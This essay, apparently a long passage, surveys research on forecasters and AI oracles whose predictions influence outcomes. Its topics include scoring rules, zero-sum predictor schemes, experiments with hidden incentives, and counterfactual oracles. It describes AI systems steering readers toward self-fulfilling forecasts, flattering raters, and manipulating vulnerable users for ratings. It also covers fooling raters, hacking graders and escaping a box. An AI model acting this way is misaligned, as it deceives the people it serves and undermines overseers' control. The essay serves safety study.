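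Chan's solution drops the accuracy score. The forecaster instead gets a fixed payment minus the expected penalty from the audit, much as a human expert might earn a salary and face the threat of investigation. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable world and does best by reporting honestly.

But the auditor has to recognise a misreport, and Chan admits this assumes some knowledge of the true probability. An auditor relying on outcomes alone would need around 700 similar cases to tell an announced 65% from an actual 61.25% with reasonable confidence. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

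Another difficulty is that Chan counts a forecast as honest if it reports the probability that held before the forecast, which the forecast itself can change. In one of his models, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. A candidate with an 80% chance of winning who receives a forecast of 80% then has a chance of only about 69%. An audit that rewards the 80% forecast would reward a number that is wrong by the time anyone uses it.

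Boeken and colleagues take a more direct route and remove the reward for certainty from the score. Suppose the forecaster announces p for n similar cases, and the event happens in a share h of them. They score the forecast by

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

where lower is better. The subtracted term corrects for the chance variation in h, so on average the score is exactly (f(p) − p)², the squared error without the variance. In the first example the best report becomes 0.6. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected score of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to favour any of them, although something still has to determine which one it announces.

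This seems to be the cleanest repair for forecasts that people can make in bulk. It needs at least two comparable cases that received the same forecast, so it can't score a prediction about a single war or election.

### Forecasting the result of each option

Readers can also ask what would happen under each action they might take. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from an epidemic. Officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. As with the hospital that gave extra care from 30% upwards, no single forecast can be right. But a forecast that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it is right whatever the officials decide.

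This works because the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision, and each half of the answer holds that decision fixed. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, the two halves could again affect the infections they predict. Hudson mentions a milder version of this problem. Someone choosing where to have lunch asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the predictor can still influence which dish they order.

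Even when the actions are described in full, the predictor can influence which one the reader takes. An example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets has two options. Option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25, and the reader will take whichever looks more likely to succeed. If the predictor is honest, the reader takes A, and the expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the reader takes B. The honest forecast for B then has an expected score of

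0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.75 · ln 0.75 = −0.562

The quadratic score rewards the same lie, with −0.1875 against −0.25. Nobody tests the false claim about A, because nobody tries A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor can guarantee that the reader ends up with the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. A rule is symmetric if it would work the same way when the outcomes swapped names. Symmetry is attractive because designers don't have to write down which outcomes they want. Boeken and colleagues also cover readers who don't simply take the option that looks best. They prove that if the designers know little about how readers choose, ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts even for the action that the reader takes.

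Hudson illustrates the possible stakes with the example of an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that gives a single number scores best by forecasting exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the care. If the unit instead asks for both numbers and compares them, an honest answer leads to extra care and an expected quadratic score of −0.16. A predictor that falsely forecasts a 95% risk with extra care gets the care withheld, and its correct forecast of 90% without it has a better expected score of −0.09. Most of these patients then die, and the hospital can check only the accurate forecast because none of them received extra care.

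Besides certainty, a predictor might steer towards a decision that pays it for correcting an earlier forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power with the help of a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns zero. If she corrects the solar forecast but says that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

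Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker must take every option with nonzero probability to give the predictor a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. The decision maker can then give more weight to the results of rarely chosen options. If an option is taken 1% of the time and its results count a hundredfold, lying about it lowers the predictor's score as much on average as if the decision maker always took it. But to take every option sometimes, the intensive-care unit would have to withhold care from some patients who it believes need it. Options taken very rarely would also provide very little training data.

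Another approach is to reward the adviser according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. The adviser then has a strong incentive to recommend the best option. But this rewards the adviser for bringing about outcomes in the world, and the designers would again have to specify which outcomes they want.

### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson, a co-author of the bank-run paper, gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. If there are n predictors, predictor i receives

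Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ s(pⱼ, q), summed over its rivals j

Here s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action the reader takes, and q is the true distribution of outcomes under that action. With two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero.

Suppose both predictors in the intensive-care example are honest. The patient gets extra care, and both predictors have an expected quadratic score of −0.16, so the difference between their scores is zero. If the hospital withheld the care, both would have an expected score of −0.09, and the difference would still be zero. An easier question raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from steering towards it.

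That removes the reason to lie, but both predictors could still tell the same lie. Hudson therefore also specifies how the reader should handle disagreement. For each action, the reader looks only at the most favourable forecast. Suppose both predictors forecast a 95% risk of death with extra care. Either one could switch to the honest 20%, and the hospital would give the care. Its rival's forecast would then be wrong by 75 points, and the honest predictor would win by 0.75² = 0.5625. Exaggerating in the other direction also fails, because if a predictor makes a bad action look good, the reader takes that action and an honest rival wins.

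Hudson proves that when the predictors all know the true probabilities and each maximises its own score, the reader takes their own preferred action and the forecasts for that action are honest. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports that no predictor would change on its own. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only this zero-sum form can achieve the result, though designers may add a term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Incentives for honesty of this kind are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

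Forecasts for the actions not taken can still be somewhat wrong. If the reader is willing to choose at random among the options they find acceptable, the predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options, without the reader having to try the terrible ones. A reader with many options can halve them with each comparison, so a thousand options need about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions that looked best. In the control condition, training explicitly rewarded models for the effect of their forecasts on the decision. These models became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across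 all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. One zero-sum version, in which the rivals were two slightly different forecasts from the same model, reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it did. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or the way the decision maker combined forecasts. Because the experiment built the incentive to steer into the control condition, it is evidence that the remedy works on models that steer, but not that ordinary training would create such models.

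The assumption that predictors share the same knowledge matters because a predictor can gain by steering the reader to a worse option if it knows more about that option than its rival does. Suppose both predictors know that option A succeeds 50% of the time. Option B succeeds 40% of the time, but only one predictor knows this, and its rival believes the figure is 10%. If the informed predictor is honest, the reader takes A and neither predictor gains. If it claims 51% for B, the reader takes B. The informed predictor is then off by 11 points and its rival by 30, and squaring those errors gives the informed predictor a lead of 0.09 − 0.0121 ≈ 0.078.

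Hudson lists unequal information as an open problem, but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one model. Using one model raises the question of collusion. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) also analyses groups of predictors that coordinate their reports. Because the scores add up to zero, the predictors can't all gain by colluding against the reader. In some versions of the scheme, cooperation among honest predictors helps to expose a dishonest one.

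This protection assumes that the predictors care only about their scores. If two copies of a model both preferred that the hospital withhold care, they could both claim a 95% risk and each score zero, the same as if they had been honest. Either could win by giving a different estimate, but two copies with the same information may well make the same choice.

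## Whether training gives a predictor a reason to steer

A forecaster that maximised its expected score would often gain by steering. But developers can use the same scoring rule in training procedures that produce very different forecasters. The optimist's best argument concerns a procedure in which the model learns only from a fixed record of the past.

### What a fixed record rewards

Suppose developers train a forecasting network on ten years of questions about bank failures. Every bank in the record has already failed or survived, so if the network gives a surviving bank a 90% chance of failing, no customer withdraws any money and the network gets a large loss. The loss doesn't favour steering, because two networks that gave the same forecasts on these questions would get the same loss, even if one of them would cause bank runs once people started to read its answers.

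Part of this argument also applies when the forecasts do affect the outcomes. If the forecast p moves slightly, and with it the resulting probability q = f(p), the expected score S(p, q) changes at the rate

∂S/∂p + ∂S/∂q · f′(p)

The first term is the gain from fitting the forecast to the world as it is. The second is the gain from changing the world, and on a fixed record it is zero because f′ is zero. With live outcomes the second term usually isn't zero, but ordinary gradient descent still leaves it out. The software compares the forecast with the outcome and adjusts the parameters as if the forecast had not affected that outcome.

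In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p and the score is quadratic. At the honest forecast of 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is 0.05. Ordinary training therefore stops at 0.6. A procedure that followed both terms would continue to 0.65, where the terms are −0.075 and 0.075 and cancel.

| Training procedure | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a fixed record | Readers' reactions never enter the training |
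| Gradient descent on live outcomes, treated as given | Settles at 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes, with the score as reward | Moves towards 0.65 |
| Keeping the copies that score best on live outcomes | Favours 0.65 |

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they led to a high reward, regardless of how they did so. It can therefore pick up the second term when gradient descent on the same outcomes does not.

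### Four ways steering could still arise

Hudson lists four routes by which a predictor might come to steer even if nobody deliberately trains it on the effects of its forecasts:

1. The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as an evolutionary training method or economic competition.
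3. The model learns only from historical data, but people then use it where it knows that it can influence the outcome, and its behaviour generalises badly.
4. Developers produce powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradients.

A model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score would be hard to detect during training, because on historical questions that forecast is the honest one. After release, the same search would return 0.65 in the example above. Developers could easily build such a search themselves by generating many candidate answers and using a second program to pick the best.

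According to Rubi and Johannes, a network is less likely to learn to maximise its score unprompted than to learn to report its probability estimates directly. Both kinds of model have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser needs a further calculation to determine its report. Under a proper scoring rule, that calculation never improves the training loss, and training tends to favour simpler solutions.

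Selection could act even on forecasters that developers trained entirely on old data. Suppose customers compare the live track records of two forecasters, one that announces 0.6 and one that announces 0.65, and keep the better one. The difference in expected score is so small that customers would need around 80,000 forecasts from each to tell the two apart reliably. If readers react more strongly, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, about 420 forecasts from each would be enough to distinguish an honest forecaster from one that always claims certainty. So competition would mostly favour steering where there are many forecasts and they have a lot of influence.

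*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a case of bad generalisation in a simple simulated world. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys later outnumbered boxes, the agent still collected them, although most were now useless. During training, the goals "open boxes" and "collect keys" had led to the same behaviour, just as "report the probability" and "get the best score" lead to the same answers on historical data. The example shows that this type of mistake happens, but not that predictors are likely to make it.

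In Hudson's experiments, removing the reward for steering, which imitates training on historical data, made models steer less. But first training models on historical data made no major difference to the main results, so models can apparently still learn to steer in later training that rewards it. This matters for chat assistants because their developers train them in stages.

Hudson says little about training methods that don't use gradients. The optimist could still rely on the fixed record, since no method can reward an effect that never occurred. But the argument about live outcomes depends on how gradient descent treats them, so it wouldn't apply to these methods.

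### Would a predictor reason about its own answers?

A predictor can only steer if it represents, in some form, that its answers have effects. In 2019 Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents, published a short story called *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. Its characters argue about whether a machine built to predict everything would start to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell argued that by default training would not give a predictor a reason to steer. Current learning algorithms look for patterns in data about themselves as they do in any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that makes good predictions, but the machine would not treat that device as itself. If it tried to predict its own next answer by simulating itself, the simulation would need another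 simulation inside it, and so on, so it would have to use a rough approximation of itself instead.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor that had learned about itself from its data would hold the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of that machinery. A simpler network would use one set of machinery for both, and would in that sense identify itself with the device it had learned about. Maxwell answered that a system doesn't automatically understand its own machinery, any more than people understand neurons because they have brains.

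Both sides of the wider debate appeal to simplicity, but their arguments are compatible. Hubinger's argument is about whether a predictor would know that the prediction is its own, while Rubi and Johannes's is about whether it would use that knowledge to choose its answer. A network could have the knowledge and still just report probabilities.

Language models pick up facts about themselves. Ngo and colleagues found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about itself, on topics such as its architecture and training. However, that version was a chat assistant and not a pure predictor, and answering questions about itself is different from using the answers to plan.

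In another exchange under Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden expected a predictor to learn to find self-fulfilling answers if developers let it make predictions and then scored it on what happened. Maxwell had been thinking of training on a dataset collected in advance, and said that Finnveden's version sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that developers might set up his version while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

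Demski added that forecasts can become self-fulfilling even if the predictor never looks for self-fulfilling ones. If someone often asks the predictor what they will do next and then tends to do what it predicts, their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The predictor learns the pattern, and its next predictions make their behaviour more regular still.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gave a small model of this kind of drift. There are two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often B occurs and predicts B that often. If it predicts B in a share x of the rounds, B occurs in a share

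x + 0.01(1 − x)

which is greater than x unless x is already 1. A machine that starts by predicting B half the time sees B in 50.5% of rounds, raises its estimate, and eventually predicts B every time. It has transformed its world without choosing any answer for its effects.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a predictor that believes extremely good predictors exist might give self-fulfilling answers even if it doesn't recognise itself as one of them. A commenter on his first post had suggested an example. Suppose the machine believes that the box on your desk always announces whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips, and you ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The lower the announced probability, the less you invest in digital storage and the more paper you buy, so the machine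 predicts that the box will announce the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The machine is the box, so it announces that probability, which turns out to be correct. This confirms the machine's belief about the box, but the example doesn't explain how the machine would come to hold that belief.

### Looking ahead to predict the next word

Steven Byrnes had been fairly optimistic about predictors. His *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* proposed that a system trained to fill in hidden parts of its data could, under certain constraints, be a safe oracle. His *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* described how this might fail if the system's answers affect what it reads next.

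He starts from the fact that predicting one word often requires predicting later words too. For example, after "I bought", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. A capable predictor may therefore compare several possible continuations of a text, pick the most coherent one, and predict the next word from that.

Suppose researchers ask such a system to name a promising material for solar cells, and then always feed it journal articles about whichever material it names. The system initially puts the probability that it will answer "pyrite" at 60%, and the probability that a confusing article will come next at 5%. It also predicts that articles about pyrite will usually be confusing. These estimates conflict, because a 60% chance of answering "pyrite" makes the chance of a confusing article much higher than 5%. The system should raise the 5%. But if it judges whole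 stories by their plausibility, it might instead lower the 60% and answer "hematite", because articles about hematite are easy to follow. It would then have chosen its answer partly because of what the answer leads to.

A commenter called interstice objected that gradient descent would not encourage a predictor to steer toward futures that are easier to predict. If a system predicts a law about potatoes and then reads about a law on corn, training makes "corn" more likely. Training never compares whole futures by how easy they would have been to predict. Byrnes's most extreme example was a system that outputs a plea for help from inside a computer chip so that someone will respond by feeding it a long row of zeros. That output would be a bad prediction of the next words, so training would immediately make it less likely.

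Byrnes accepted that the step from 60% to 5% is illogical and that training doesn't directly reward it. He still thought it could occur as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as searching for any pattern relevant to the coming text. People make similar mistakes when they reject an argument because they dislike its conclusion. He was unsure what goal, if any, such a system would pursue.

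This seems to be a plausible source of occasional bad answers, but it is a weaker source of consistent steering because further training tends to correct these mistakes. Byrnes also noted that developers could avoid the solar-cell problem by fixing the training data in advance. He found it much harder to rule out a system that works out by abstract reasoning that people will react to its answers. He said he didn't know whether ordinary language models behave this way, and asked for someone to test it.

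### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents simple tests of whether a learning algorithm will exploit its influence on its own data. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if training would lead the learner to pursue it. An incentive is hidden if the learner would not pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training.

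In one test, a predictor guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best honest guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, an honest predictor has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A predictor that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. Each such guess adds about 0.25 to the error at the current step and reduces the error at the next step by 1.

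Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test and almost never learned to guess above 0.5 to get easier numbers. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, without changing the loss. This method trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and slightly changes settings such as how fast each copy learns. With large populations, the predictors often failed the test, because a copy that happened to guess above 0.5 got easier numbers, scored better and was copied.

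The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choice. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but a full point less in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so an agent that learned as intended would defect. Agents did defect with ordinary training, but with population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the populations were large and selection was frequent.

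Agents can also fail this test without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs, although Krueger and colleagues again set it to ignore future rewards. In the failed runs, the agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, probably because an agent tends to repeat its previous choice. It therefore mostly records rewards of 0 for cooperating after it has cooperated and −0.5 for defecting after it has defected, so defecting doesn't look better.

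Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users returned more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the recommender also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change only above about 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker ones weren't good enough to exploit their influence.

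As a remedy, the researchers also tried repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes the next question easier passes the benefit to a rival. This reduced steering to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, though some small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work in the news simulation.

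These learners were tiny, and the predictor in the first test had only two adjustable numbers, so it couldn't reason. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what different procedures reward, but hardly any about what a large language model would work out for itself. They also suggest a practical concern, because a company that releases several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best with live users is running a slow form of population-based training.

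### Myopia

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma were supposed to be myopic. An oracle is myopic if it chooses each answer only by how that answer will score, ignoring later questions. Rubi and Johannes think many training procedures may well produce myopic oracles by default, but they wrote that existing methods could neither guarantee this nor check for it.

An oracle that isn't myopic could have strange preferences about its own future. Under the logarithmic score, for example, a forecast can score at most zero, and every uncertain forecast scores less. An oracle that maximised the sum of all its scores would do best if nobody ever asked it anything again. If developers added a large constant to each score, it would instead do best with an endless stream of questions. Neither oracle would stand out in training if its answers there couldn't affect which questions came next.

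Myopia removes the incentive to influence future questions, but even a perfectly myopic forecaster, like the one that announces 0.65 instead of 0.6, can have an incentive to influence the outcome it is forecasting. Rubi and Johannes think this influence might be small enough to be safe, partly because people who hear that their plans will end badly can change them. That protection fails when each person does best by going along with a forecast of a bad outcome, as when investors sell because they expect a crash.

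Whether an oracle has a reason to steer also depends on when its forecast is scored. One oracle might choose the forecast that looks most accurate when it answers, while another tries to be accurate when the question is settled. If the second oracle later gets a chance to affect the event, it has a reason to make its old forecast come true. Historical training data contain no such chances, so both oracles would look the same during training.

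Rubi and Johannes also describe how a myopic oracle could still act for the long term. If it treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies choose, it might give a slightly worse answer now because doing so suggests that earlier and later copies are helping it in the same way. The cooperating Q-learners developed a similar pattern through a much simpler mechanism, since their current choice was correlated with their previous one.

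### Assistants trained on ratings

The argument from a fixed record doesn't apply to the chat assistants most people use, because the ratings in their later training depend on how a reader reacts to each answer.

A simplified calculation shows how this can produce flattery. Developers often show raters two answers and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

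1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters with a mistaken opinion prefer an answer that agrees with them to an accurate one 70% of the time. The reward model learns to score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the assistant's training then favours agreement. If the raters were experts who chose the accurate answer 80% of the time, that answer would score about 1.39 higher. So the assistant learns to give accurate answers when raters can recognise them and to agree with raters otherwise, even though no rater intended to reward flattery.

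Ngo and colleagues cite research finding that models trained on human feedback learn to match their answers to a person's stated views. They also describe a simulated robot claw trained on people's ratings of its attempts to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up after a conversation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

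Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising the misbehaviour people notice can teach a model to misbehave in subtler ways, so filtering out bad answers during training may not solve the problem.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose settings where manipulation would be rewarded. Real users might react differently, and a developer might notice the problem in other ways. Still, the system tested is much closer to today's assistants than Krueger's two-number predictor is, and the experiment shows that a system that only produces text can learn to choose its text according to who is reading it.

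It is harder to say whether the models were steering in the strict sense. Training selected answers for their effects on users, but a model could have learned a simple habit, such as using a certain tactic whenever a user sounds lonely, without predicting what the tactic would do. The user is manipulated in either case. The difference matters in new situations, where a habit may fail because its usual cues are missing, but a model that predicts its readers' reactions could adapt.

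Developers also train assistants on whether they complete tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, which again rewards the effects of the text. Passing a test on an isolated computer doesn't require influencing anybody. But Ngo and colleagues imagine that a model rewarded for stock market profits might learn to manipulate prices, and that one rewarded for making popular software might design it to be addictive.

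An assistant trained in these ways might not steer when someone asks it for a forecast. It might have learned only to please the person asking, for example by giving a founder an optimistic figure without taking account of how investors will react to it. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for forecasts before and after its training on ratings, in a simulated market where they know the reaction function. In the example from the start of this section, they could check whether its answers moved from 0.6 towards 0.65 or towards whatever the person asking hoped to hear.

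## Counterfactual oracles, which are rewarded only for answers nobody reads

A forecaster that learns from old records can't influence the events in them, but old records go out of date. Scoring it on current events keeps it up to date but lets it influence those events, because people read the forecasts and react. The counterfactual oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, is scored on current events, but only when nobody has read its answer. Unlike their low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a list that excludes dangerous answers, it can give any answer, but it gets no reward for a dangerous one.

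### How one question runs

Let F be the number people want to know, such as a company's profit next year.

1. People ask the oracle for F, having specified exactly what F is and where software will later look up its value.
2. The oracle chooses an answer o, without knowing whether anybody will read it.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, happens. The designers give E a small probability, say 1%.
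4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the software shuts it down. Only then do people see the answer.
5. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

The order of events in step 4 makes the design safe in theory. An answer that persuaded people to release the system could take effect only after the oracle had received its reward of zero. If the same answer were erased, nobody would read it, and the automated system would score it as a bad forecast.

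The oracle isn't rewarded for accuracy when people read its answer. Readers get a useful answer only because the oracle must choose it before the draw decides whether it will be erased, so the same answer has to serve in both cases. If the oracle could predict the draw, it could be accurate when the answer would be erased and give any answer otherwise, without losing reward.

### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

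Armstrong and O'Rourke set the reward to

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. Below, E followed by brackets means an average, and E on its own means the erasure event. Occasions without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

E(R) = P(E) · E(S(F, o) | E)

With the quadratic score −(F − o)², this becomes

E(R) = −P(E) · [(o − E(F | E))² + Var(F | E)]

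where Var is the variance. Nobody reads o when E happens, so o can't change either the average E(F | E) or the variance. The oracle can only shrink the squared gap, which is zero when

o = E(F | E)

The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. P(E) multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rarer shrinks the reward without changing the best answer. Other proper scoring rules give the same result.

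Steering towards a more certain outcome therefore gains the oracle nothing, because the variance belongs to a situation that the answer can't affect.

The design doesn't limit the length of an answer. People can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Under one suitable score, honestly reporting a probability of q earns q² on average, so naming an outcome with a 50% chance earns 0.25 and naming one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Likelier outcomes earn more, but the oracle can respond to this only by naming the outcome that was already the most likely.

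However, the argument covers only the parts of an answer that the score measures. If software checks a number and people also read a paragraph of explanation, the reward does not determine what the paragraph contains.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes the sum of 70% of that amount and 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received a company's identity, predicted the profit, and learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased unread.

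Its error on erased episodes fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts that people read did not.

For example, Company 20's profit is 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so the trained oracle answers 6. If that forecast is published, the profit becomes 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8. A forecast p that remains correct after publication must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5. All three numbers are correct answers to different questions, and the oracle is trained to answer the first.

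In this set-up, the published forecast is always too low by 30% of the unread profit. If all the companies come up equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts settles at about 19, a typical error of 4.4 on profits that would range from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecasts. Anyone who knew the reaction rule could calculate the 7.8 from the 6, but readers of real forecasts seldom know such a rule.

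A network that only has to learn 26 numbers can't plan an escape, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the design would restrain a capable system. It is more useful for illustrating what the answers mean. It also shows the difference between reach and steering, since the published answer of 6 raised the company's profit by 1.8 although nothing in training rewarded the oracle for raising it.

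### Later versions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward at all, and Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it didn't. In Armstrong's version, a predictor reads a history of observations and its own past predictions, then predicts the next observation. When an erasure happens, the software adds a marker to the history. The predictor is always asked for the best prediction for a history that ends with this marker, even when people will read the result. If no information leaks out, the next observation after the marker has the same probabilities whatever the prediction was.

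Armstrong considers this easier to interpret than an ordinary predictor with readers, which can be correct only by finding a self-confirming forecast. We have no idea what that forecast will be unless we understand very well how the world reacts. He also suggests running the predictor with and without the marker and comparing the results. For company 20, ideal predictions would be 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it, which would indicate that the forecast has a lot of influence. The prediction without the marker is self-confirming, so it would be sensible to keep it from investors.

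Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. Each occasion on which the oracle's answer is erased is a training example, and its label is the outcome, which the answer must not influence. A comment under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* similarly separates training episodes, which a secure automated system scores, from use episodes, in which people read the answer and the oracle learns nothing.

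Dai credits the main idea to Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Christiano proposed choosing training examples at random from the system's current cases, after it has answered them. As long as the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't tell training cases from ordinary ones. Training cases from a fixed record, by contrast, may differ noticeably from current ones. A bank forecaster trained on ten years of calm data may fail in a crisis, whereas a random sample of this week's questions would include the crisis. Dai adds that current techniques might still perform very badly while the system adjusts.

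The design can also be drawn as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that Tom Everitt and colleagues drew it in 2019 as a "twin diagram", which shows two versions of a situation side by side. In one, people read the answer, and in the other they don't. The reward depends on the unread version, so no path runs from the answer through readers' actions to the reward.

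Holtman's own design erases answers only in a planning model. The system learns from real observations how the world works, then builds the model so that people in it always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would be most accurate in that model and displays it in the real world, so users always get an answer.

The system's records, however, contain no blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. That seems reasonable for routine questions. But investors expecting a forecast might take a blank screen as a bad sign, and Holtman's system would have no direct evidence of how they react, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures would provide it.

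### What the oracle would have to be like

The derivation assumes a system that maximises only this reward. In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner pointed out that a physical machine calculates the score, and that the oracle's output could in principle affect that machine. Relying on a grader that is hard to hack therefore has the same weakness as relying on a box that is hard to escape.

Dai at first thought there was little to hack if software stored the answer in memory and later used a simple formula to compare it with the outcome. Christiano commented that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for hacking the grader. He saw the worry as an inner alignment problem, which concerns whether a trained system's own criteria match what its training rewarded.

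Dai first thought that solving this inner alignment problem would fully answer Turner, but then changed his mind. A system that aims to minimise the gap between its answer and the outcome could do so by changing the outcome, if it found a way out of its box. The designers need a system that minimises the gap while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

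Christiano's point and Dai's are compatible. Training on erased episodes rewards tampering only if it succeeds, which supports Christiano's point. But, as with forecasters trained on historical data, the scores don't show whether a system would tamper if it could or simply reports its estimate.

### The price of rare erasures

With an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle gets one scored answer for every hundred questions. If it needs 1,000 scored answers to learn a subject, people must ask it 100,000 questions. A rate of 10% reduces that to 10,000, but readers lose one answer in ten.

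Sometimes a lost answer does harm. If the hospital patients from earlier get extra care only when doctors see a high forecast, a 1% erasure rate would leave 100 out of 10,000 such patients without a forecast. About 50 more of them would return, because 60% return without extra care and 10% return with it. In the discussion of a contest that Armstrong ran, participants suggested "erasure insurance", which would pay users when they lost an answer. This could work for investors, but money is a poor substitute for medical care.

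Rare erasures also make the design more sensitive to faults. Suppose 1% of answers are erased, and a fault causes the system to be rewarded for 1% of the answers people read. Read and erased answers would then have almost equal weight in the reward. The best answer for company 20 would move from 6 to about 6.6, which is harmless in itself, but an answer that led to the system's release would again have some chance of being rewarded.

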